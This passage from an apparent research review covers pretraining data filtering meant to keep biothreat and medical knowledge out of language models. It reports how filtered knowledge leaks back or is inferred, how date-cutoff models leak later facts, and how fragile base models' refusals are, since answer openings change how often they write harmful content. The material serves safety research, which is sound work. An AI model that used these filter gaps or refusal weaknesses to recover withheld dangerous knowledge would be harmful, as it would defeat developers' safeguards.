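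Many of these answers drift towards subjects the filter left in. Rathi and Radford didn't count psychology, mental illness or wellness as medicine, so the filter kept text on those subjects, and the models seem to have filled the gap with it. None of the printed answers includes an admission that the model doesn't know. The answers can be fluent and completely wrong, which matters if a developer filters out a subject but still lets the public ask about it.

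The model trained with whole medical documents removed gave better answers. It attributed botulism to the wrong bacteria but connected the illness with food. It correctly named anticoagulants as a treatment for a blood clot in an artery, and chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments for lung cancer, even though the same kind of model scored around chance on the entrance and licensing exams. The paper prints answers to only five randomly chosen questions, which is too few to show how often this happens. But the answers do show that a difficult exam can miss basic knowledge. If every question requires specialist knowledge, a model with no medical knowledge and one with a layperson's basic knowledge will both score near chance.

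### From test scores to practical capability

A low score on a hard test is therefore better evidence that a model lacks expertise than that it lacks basic knowledge. For weapons, expertise may matter more, since the basic facts are easy to find elsewhere. But WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can recognise facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real misuse may also require interpreting images, using tools and carrying out a task over many steps, none of which their questions measure.

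Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. A model that can pick the right technique from a list of four may never suggest it when asked an open question, so a multiple-choice score can overstate how much a model would help. Long tasks make this gap larger. Suppose a task requires ten separate facts, and the user has no other way to learn them. A model that knows each fact with probability 0.9 will have all ten about 35% of the time, compared with about 3% at a probability of 0.7. A filter that removes only part of the knowledge could therefore prevent most attempts that would otherwise succeed.

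The calculation overstates the effect of filtering because it assumes that the facts are independent and that the user can't find or check any of them without the model. A trained biologist who is missing one step needs only one correct answer, and can look up or test the rest. Multiple-choice scores are still useful for comparing two models trained the same way, but they don't measure how much harder a filter would make a real attack. Judging free-text answers, as Rathi and Radford did, is closer to actual use. For a dangerous subject, experts would have to write the questions and check the answers, and publishing the results would be risky.

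### The cost to neighbouring subjects

The general tests miss some of the damage a filter does because most of their questions are far from the subject removed. Chen and colleagues found that when the filter was too aggressive, scores fell most on harmless chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant fall on those subjects or on any other harmless test. Rathi and Radford likewise report no noticeable loss on the humanities or on science outside biology and medicine, and only a slight loss on biology from token filtering.

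Glarou and Jaggi found clearer harm from filtering with a more sensitive measure. They removed the most medical text, a fifth of the corpus by tokens, and measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In a model of about 1 billion parameters, the loss rose by 1.27 on medicine, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. Across the four model sizes they trained, the increase on biology was between a quarter and a little over a third of the increase on medicine. Token filtering raised the loss more on both subjects, but in a similar proportion.

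These findings differ mainly because accuracy misses gradual changes that show up in loss. This is especially true for small models, whose accuracy can be near chance, as Glarou and Jaggi note. So "no significant drop" in a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a small model lost no knowledge.

How researchers choose what to remove also accounts for some of the knowledge lost outside the target subject. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, all of which biology courses teach. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the documents in their corpus as medical, but by their own token labels, only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. The model could have learned something else from the other half.

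### Why some filters seem to remove everything

The test format explains much of the apparent conflict. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed all of the model's above-chance accuracy on cloze questions and 42% of it on the robust multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues used multiple choice and didn't exclude questions that a model could guess, so the closest comparison is with O'Brien and colleagues' scores on all the WMDP-Bio questions. On those, the model scored 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. Above-chance accuracy therefore fell by 46% and 42%, not far from Chen and colleagues' 33%, given that estimate's wide margin of error.

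Measuring loss on whole texts can make even perfect removal look partial. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 2 million synthetic children's stories, each with a known topic, so they could filter out a topic without classification errors. They scored each model on a topic by the share of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, whereas models scored about 0.99 on topics they had trained on. Predicting such a story mostly takes ordinary English, which the model can learn from the other topics. A score of 0.65 on virology papers therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that a model knows 65% of virology.

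Format can't explain why Rathi and Radford's models also fell to around chance on multiple choice. The most likely reason is how much their filter removed. It targeted nearly all of clinical medicine, including symptoms, treatments and disease, and closely matched the exam topics. The weapons filters had to leave in general biology and chemistry, which a model can use to eliminate wrong options or work out the right one. The strength of the models probably matters too. Rathi and Radford's unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on the exams to show whether filtering had worked, which suggests that the largest one may not have scored far above chance even without filtering.

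The text that replaces removed documents probably matters less. To give both training sets the same number of documents, Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool and required them to pass the filter. Any that the filter wrongly let through would have returned a little of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues mostly repeated documents that had already passed, so the model saw whatever their filter had missed slightly more often. With the weak filter, the replacements in the annealing mix were documents that the word list had flagged. If replacement text mattered a great deal, the model with the weak filter should have shown clearly more biothreat knowledge than the one with the strong filter. There was no clear difference between them, as the model with the weak filter scored 2.3 points higher on cloze and 1.4 points lower on multiple choice.

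All three studies used fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. That model scored 43% on the robust questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A model trained for longer on more text would have more knowledge for a filter to remove, but it would also be trained on more of the documents that the filter missed.

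## How can knowledge survive a filter, and does model size matter?

When a filter removes 97% of the documents on a topic, a model can still learn a good deal from the remaining 3%. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text after cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share. Rust had made up 0.22% of the text, so roughly 66 tokens in every million remained. Where the next token required knowledge of Rust, the model predicted it correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at predicting other text. On 212 programming tasks, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The study had no model of that size trained without any Rust, so some of this ability may have come from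 similar languages.

### Leaks in models with a cut-off year

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are a natural test of leakage. The forget domain is everything that happened afterwards, so leaks are easy to recognise. Researchers build these models to study the past, or to test forecasting with a model whose training data can't include the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text and lists several other models with date cut-offs. These include ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has versions with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

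*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest models trained only on old text, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team removed documents flagged by a classifier that detects short word sequences typical of later writing, but some later knowledge still got in. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, with the wrong year for two of them. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that this can happen when a modern document has the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or when an old book comes with a modern introduction or footnotes.

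Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two leaked facts in their model, TypewriterLM, to volumes of long-running series, which the library catalogue dated by the year the series began. The facts were the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They also asked several models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model added correct information beyond what the question contained.

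| Model | Parameters | Last year of text | Earlier events explained | Later events explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 13 billion | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, post-trained | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

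The leakage rates are tiny, but the models also do poorly on much of what they are supposed to know. A model that can't explain half the events before its cut-off will also fail to explain many later events that did leak in. Post-training raised talkie's score on both kinds of event, which suggests that the base model knew more about both than its answers showed. On a stricter test that also required the right year, talkie's leakage rate was 0.0%, even though it can name Roosevelt. A score near zero on a sample of facts therefore doesn't show that a corpus is clean. The looser scores may overstate leakage, since a model can sometimes guess sensible details from the description in the question.

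Knowledge can also come back through text that other models produce. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and after that stage an early version wrote in bulleted lists, which were uncommon in 1930. To avoid such leaks, Luo and colleagues restricted the training answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words. A developer who filters out virology faces the same problem if a model that knows virology writes the post-training data.

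The modern footnote in an old book is a fragment inside an otherwise harmless document, like the scattered phrases that taught GPT-2 some French. Rathi and Radford note that examples in the prompt were enough to draw that French out of the model. None of these studies measured how many mentions a model needs before it learns a particular fact, so a developer can't use them to work out how low a filter's miss rate has to be.

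### Inference from the text that remains

Even if a filter removed every direct statement of a fact, the remaining text might still imply it. For example, the distances from an unnamed city to a dozen known cities are enough to identify it, though no single distance is. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models make such inferences during training. They fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the data implied a piece of information but never stated it. The models could then state the information and use it in other tasks, without writing out their reasoning. They sometimes succeeded even when they failed to make the same inference from examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

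A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), studies a model's related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain data it receives later. But fine-tuning on a dataset built around one hidden fact is a much easier setting than pretraining, where the relevant clues may be thousands of documents apart. Treutlein and colleagues call for more realistic tests and closer study of model size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

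Marosi and Antal come closer to an answer, though they tested a harmless skill. In chess, a player whose king is under attack ("in check") must respond with a move that ends the attack. Marosi and Antal trained small models on records of games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on positions with a check. The legal reply the models ranked highest was the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, but a different one was legal in each position. Among the models trained without checks, the largest (163 million parameters) ranked the legal move higher in both positions 78% of the time, and the smallest (9.7 million) did so 65% of the time. Models trained on all games scored 93–97%. A model that ignored the board would score zero because it would rank the two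 moves the same way in both positions.

The first of these results is less impressive than it looks because it only compares legal moves with each other. In a variant of the experiment, replies to check appeared in the model's input, but the model was never trained to predict them. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. It had learned what a good reply looks like but had not fully learned that it must respond to the check.

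A model can learn much more about some filtered skills than others from the remaining text. In a standard text notation for molecules, a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. A model that was never trained to predict those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004 and wrote another atom instead. In chess, a model seems to learn part of the missing rule from the many positions outside check in which a careless move would expose the king. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training on those positions, their estimate of what the rest of the corpus contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%. A virology filter that keeps immunology and cell biology may therefore keep much of what a model needs to make good guesses about virology.

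### How missed examples and inference combine

Marosi and Antal propose a formula for how much of a skill survives. They measure skill as odds, which for chess means the probability of a legal escape from check divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king exposed. For two models that are equally good at predicting all other text:

filtered odds / unfiltered odds = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

In this formula, f is the share of the skill's examples that remains, and τ is what the rest of the corpus contributes, as a fraction of what the full set of examples would add. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 late. The next table applies the formula to a perfect filter and to one that misses 3% of the examples.

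| Stage of training | τ | Odds left by a perfect filter | Odds left when 3% of examples remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 | 13% of unfiltered | 16% of unfiltered |
| Late | 0.015 | 1.5% of unfiltered | 4.4% of unfiltered |

The missed examples hardly matter early in training, because the model learns far more from the rest of the corpus, but late in training they account for two thirds of what is left. The formula also implies that the odds can't drop below f times the unfiltered model's odds, however far τ falls, so a filter that misses 3% can reduce them at most about 33-fold.

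The formula predicted the results closely for check in chess and fairly well for country capitals in 7-billion-parameter models. For other skills, Marosi and Antal had to fit an extra parameter. They usually removed examples by leaving them in the text but not training on them, as in loss masking. Deleting whole chess games that contained a check delayed learning 78–87% as much.

### The compute slowdown

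Rathi and Radford measured the effect of model size most directly. They trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and recorded each model's loss on medical text. For every filtered model, they then read off the unfiltered models' trend line how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute slowdown:

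slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained using token filtering with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000. The slowdown for document filtering was about 30.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, which makes the document-filtered model comparable at medicine to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, which gives about 22 million parameters for token removal. This is well below the smallest model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending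 the trend line past the models they trained. A safer reading is "several hundred or more".

Loss on medical text also favours token filtering as a measure, because it tracks how well a model predicts medical words, and a token filter stops the model from being trained to do this. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this bias for loss masking, which is one reason they also tested their largest models with exams and open questions. Token filtering still lowered performance more than document filtering on those tests, but the answers showed no difference comparable to the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

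### Why the gap grows with size

Both slowdowns were smaller in smaller models. As compute increases, every model gets better at medical text, but the unfiltered ones improve faster because they keep learning from medical documents. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the two sets of losses fall along roughly straight lines with different slopes. If unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−α and filtered loss to C^−β, where C is compute and β is smaller than α, then:

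slowdown is proportional to C^(1 − β/α)

If the filtered slope were half the unfiltered one, for example, a hundred times more compute would increase the slowdown tenfold.

Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering appear to contradict this. Document filtering raised the loss on answers to medical questions by between 1.24 and 1.39 at all four of their model sizes, with no upward trend as size increased. Token filtering raised it by 2.39 in the smallest model and 3.04 in the largest, but they removed more text at the largest size, which probably explains some of the difference.

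A constant gap in loss can mean a growing slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose that unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−0.1 and filtering always adds 0.3. The slowdown is (3.3/3.0)^10, or about 2.6, when the unfiltered loss is 3.0, and (2.3/2.0)^10, or about 4.0, when it is 2.0. The two studies also used different medical text, so their results needn't match exactly. The claim that filtering gets more effective with scale is much stronger when effectiveness is measured by compute than when it is measured by loss.

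Marosi and Antal found that size matters mainly because larger models reach a lower loss in training. They compared chess models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters at equal loss on all other positions. Keeping only a tenth of the check examples delayed learning the skill by a similar amount at every size, and making the model ten times larger changed the delay by at most 0.03 in loss. The value of τ also showed no trend with size, but it fell as the models improved, which widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. The gap widened much more when no check examples remained than when 30% did, as the formula implies.

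A filtered model's loss on medical text still falls with compute, only more slowly, so the slowdown doesn't imply that a larger filtered model knows less than a smaller one. The 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^20 arithmetic operations to train, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained with 10^26 operations would have about 250,000 times as much compute, so it would need a 250,000-fold slowdown to remain as poor at medicine as the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model. We don't know whether the slowdown would grow that much. A developer who needs to keep a model's dangerous knowledge below a fixed level should look at that level rather than the slowdown, which only compares the model with its unfiltered counterpart.

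### What label errors do to the slowdown

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test how such errors affect filtering, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even this small increase made filtering much less effective, but once the labels were bad, further errors did little harm. Improving a good classifier therefore helps filtering more than making the same improvement to a poor one.

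A developer with a poor classifier can partly make up for it by lowering the threshold and removing much more text. This removes nearly all the medical text but also a lot of harmless text, leaving the model less from which to learn everything else. Rathi and Radford found that this hurt larger models less, and that with enough compute the most aggressive filters gave the best balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other subjects. Those filters also made models worse at everything, so this approach suits only developers with compute to spare.

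Labels for single tokens may not be necessary either. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, though the gap widened as models grew. In another test, larger classifiers were trained on labels from a small, weak one. The larger token classifier outperformed the classifier that labeled its data, but the larger document classifier did not match it. Training on weak labels could help filter dangerous subjects, for which good labels are scarce.

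Random flips are an easier test than real mistakes in one respect. They leave a few scattered words from every medical topic, whereas a real classifier tends to repeat the same mistake. If it fails to recognise laboratory notes or forum posts as virology, the model gets complete, coherent documents of that kind. That is probably worse than scattered words, even when the average error rate is the same.

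### Can abler models work out what is missing?

People discovered everything in the forget domain without being able to read about it first. A model with enough general science and reasoning ability might do the same, in which case filtering would delay weak models from acquiring dangerous knowledge but fail to keep it from the strongest ones. This is the most serious argument against relying on the upward trend in the slowdown, and few studies have tested it directly.

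Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could reinvent 20 classic algorithms. Pretraining a separate model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning to suppress one algorithm at a time in three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model then tried to solve a programming problem that required the missing algorithm to finish within the time limit. The models could run code, and a copy of the same model commented on failed attempts. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model recovered the algorithm in 128 trials.

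The algorithms the models recovered were mostly simple. All three models usually found Kadane's algorithm, a short way to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. None found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which depends on a non-obvious rearrangement of the arithmetic. When given a step-by-step description in words, the 12-billion-parameter model succeeded with Strassen's method 88% of the time, so it could still write the program once it was told the method.

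Unlearning may leave traces of an algorithm, so some of the successes could be recall, and Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit for these models. They also found that blocking a model from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, lowered recovery by 19–39%. Much of what looks like reasoning in the original models therefore seems to start from a remembered name. A much smaller test, with only five episodes, in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests the same. A 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival scientific accounts was a reinterpretation of the other. It was right 87% of the time when the accounts named people and concepts, but only 48%, about chance, when the names were disguised.

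Models trained only on text from before a cut-off year avoid the problem of leftover traces, provided no later text has slipped into their corpus. Levine and colleagues gave theirs a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after the cut-off, and asked for new programs. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on the modern web, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model talkie was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Performance rose slowly but steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues also mention a harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

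These results are weak evidence about today's best models, which are far more capable than any model in the tests. They are better evidence about which knowledge is at risk. A model can work out an algorithm by logic and check a guess by running it, but it can't work out a country's capital, or how a particular mutation changes the behaviour of a virus, if nothing in the corpus bears on it. A strong model could still narrow down the possibilities and suggest experiments, which might be all that a trained biologist needs. So filtering should work best for arbitrary facts and measurements, and worst for methods that an expert could reconstruct from a textbook.

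Rathi and Radford also worry that the effect of filtering might grow with model size and then shrink again, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few documents that slipped through, or from a handful of examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. Marosi and Antal's results give some support to the first possibility, since the further their models had progressed without a skill, the fewer examples they needed to learn it afterwards. Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to be useful, because a model that has to work out medicine step by step will produce a lot of visible reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect this.

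The public experiments use models much smaller than those for which this would matter most. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and called for work beyond 7 billion, which is the largest size in Marosi and Antal's study and about the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Roland and colleagues tested their modular alternative to filtering at 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines scale in protein models. Anthropic has described its experience with filtering for larger models only in outline. A larger model trained only on text from before a cut-off year might provide the next useful evidence. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text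 were available for a successor.

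## How does a base model behave before any post-training?

Most of the filtering experiments scored base models, so their results depend partly on how a model responds to a prompt before it is trained as an assistant. A base model continues whatever text it gets. Software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, and the result usually reads like more of the same document.

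For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the continuations with the real second halves. The base models continued the texts without instructions, but the post-trained models had to be told to, because they otherwise tended to summarise the passage, rate it or answer a question in it. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style, differing from the original about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. In Czech, neither it nor davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, wrote usable text.

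### One question in three documents

The text around a question therefore determines what kind of reply follows. The table gives an invented example.

| Text given to the model | A likely continuation |
|---|---|
| "Why is the sea salty?" and nothing else | "Why do rivers bend? Why is sand yellow?", as on a school worksheet |
| The same question as the title of a forum post, with a username and a date | A joke about whales, then a second poster who corrects it |
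| The same question after three solved ones, each laid out as "Question: ... Answer: ..." | "Rivers wash minerals into it.", then a new question |

In the third case, the solved questions show the model that a short, correct answer should come next, without changing its weights. The model keeps writing after it answers, so the tester's software has to cut the text off at the end of the line.

Small changes in prompt layout can make a base model look incapable of a task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart asked models to predict choices such as accepting or rejecting an offer. Their usual prompt ended in the middle of a structured record, where the decision belonged, and base models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions. With a looser ending, that share fell below 10%.

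### The first words of an answer

How well a base model solves problems also depends on how its answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 normally solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. It solved 78% when its answers began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model solved 75%. Qwen3 14B's score rose from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright".

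Answers that began with "Okay" were longer, but length doesn't explain their higher scores. "Okay" still helped when the researchers cut all answers to the same length, and some other openings produced answers that were twice as long but scored lower than answers with no fixed opening.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the annealing data, in which 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay". To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the annealing mix and retrained the model from the same checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening, the score rose from 2.4% on the original mix to 37.2% on the edited one, close to the 38.3% with "Okay" on that mix. Before the edit, the "Chicken" opening had made the model ignore one problem and invent another about chicken nuggets. In a separate run, the team replaced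 "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then raised the score from 6% to 17%.

The original 42% therefore reflects both the model's mathematical ability and how often it happened to begin well. However, the team found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect may be unusually strong in models such as Olmo 3, whose training data repeatedly pairs the same opening with careful reasoning.

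### Toxic text from harmless prompts

A model that continues web text will sometimes continue it with insults. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves to five early language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier called Perspective scored their toxicity. Even when the prompt was harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic ranged from 44% to 60% across the models, and was 50% for GPT-3.

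That is the chance over 25 attempts. If every prompt were equally risky, a 50% chance would correspond to a toxic rate of 2.7% per continuation:

1 − (1 − 0.027)^25 ≈ 0.50

The true average is probably higher because some prompts are far riskier than others. But the prompts weren't typical web text. Gehman and colleagues took half of their sentences from those that the classifier scored as toxic, and usually only one half of a toxic sentence was itself toxic. At least a third of the harmless prompts must therefore be the beginnings of toxic sentences. The study shows that a base model can produce abusive text from a harmless prompt, but it overstates how often this would happen with ordinary text.

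More recent base models still produce toxic text from harmless prompts, and their post-trained versions do so much less. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a toxicity rate on harmless prompts of 20.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for the post-trained version. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 21.7% and 4.7%. On toxic prompts, Llama's rate fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, which is proportionally a much smaller drop. The study is small and describes its rate as an average toxicity score, so its percentages are not comparable with those from 2020, and the gap between the versions is more informative than either number.

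Both studies rely on the Perspective classifier, which tends to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. When Gehman and colleagues labelled 100 of GPT-2's continuations by hand, their labels matched Perspective's 80% of the time.

### Why base models sometimes refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests, though researchers often assumed that models learn to do so only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, in a format that marked where an assistant's reply should begin. On average, the base models refused 48% of the time, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both base and chat models refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so they probably missed some refusals. Replies that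 weren't refusals could also be useless, particularly those from the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters.

One explanation for base models' refusals is that recent web text contains chatbot transcripts. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have posted many of its replies online, including refusals, and a model trained on those pages could learn to continue a harmful request with a refusal. Published transcripts seem to affect later models. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, a blog post about conversations written by a DeepSeek base model, cites Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes produced text resembling transcripts from a published safety paper. In the refusal study, the two models trained after ChatGPT's release also refused in language much like a chatbot's.

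But a model can learn to refuse without chatbot text. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web pages collected before ChatGPT came out, and it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were worded as not understanding or not being able to help. A contributor reported in the post's comments that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of the requests. It refused all of them when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were also worded as being unable to help. People wrote "Sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots did, and a refusal is a plausible next line when a polite assistant receives a shocking request. Chatbot transcripts probably still affect how often newer base models refuse and how they word it.

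Developers' choices may also contribute. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and added instruction data, as the Olmo 3 team did. They also pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. Retraining one model with and without chatbot text, much as Wang and colleagues did with "okay", would show how much each of these causes matters.

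Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had mainly strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in the two newer models, but had changed LLaMA 1 more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) weakens the first part of that conclusion. It found that post-training changes the internal signal associated with refusal, and that the base model's signal has only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

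These refusals are fragile. Wang and colleagues tested Olmo 3's base model on 450 requests, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both kinds, including a question about stopping a Python program. Trivial differences between other openings changed how often it wrote harmful content, from almost never to often.

### Do a base model's probabilities match its accuracy?

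A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them should be correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by probability and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average probability in bin|

If a model gave every answer a probability of 80% and got 60% of them right, its error would be 0.20.

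In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. They read the probabilities of all four answer letters directly from the models. The post-trained figures are for the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
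|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six post-trained models answered more questions correctly than the base models, but their probabilities were less reliable. Most of the increase in error remained when the post-trained models got the same plain prompt as the base models, so the chat format accounted for only a small part of it.

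Even in base models, confidence stated in words is much less well calibrated than token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the calibration error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. A base model's confidence is therefore useful mainly to someone who can read its token probabilities.

Open questions are harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. All the prompts included five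 worked examples.

Their explanation starts from the loss used in pretraining. Suppose a model gives a set of answers a probability of 0.7, but only 60% are correct. Treating each question as simply right or wrong, its average loss is:

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest possible value for these questions. Pretraining should produce this simple improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it is about to give. This is consistent with the results for base models that reasoned step by step. They couldn't predict which answer their reasoning would reach, and they were poorly calibrated on mathematics. Their most common answer was usually right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy would justify.

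Preference training and reinforcement learning reward good answers and don't use this loss, so they can break the match between probability and accuracy. In one family of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but got much worse after preference training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

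Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the Llama 2 base model's answers less than the chat model's. This is consistent with the large effects of prompt format, because a paraphrase keeps the layout that leads a base model to answer.

None of this guarantees that a base model will show low confidence on a subject filtered out of its training data, because the theory covers questions similar to the training text, and filtering makes questions on that subject less similar to it.

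### Which version is more like people?

Two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that post-trained models are often the wrong choice to stand in for human participants in social science research. Social scientists increasingly use language models this way, and they usually choose post-trained ones because they are easier to prompt.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of written records from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each record includes the instructions, what the participant saw and every response in order. In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether a string of letters was an English word, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A good model of people must assign some probability to such mistakes. The researchers measured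 each model's loss on the participants' responses, so a lower loss meant a closer match to human behaviour.

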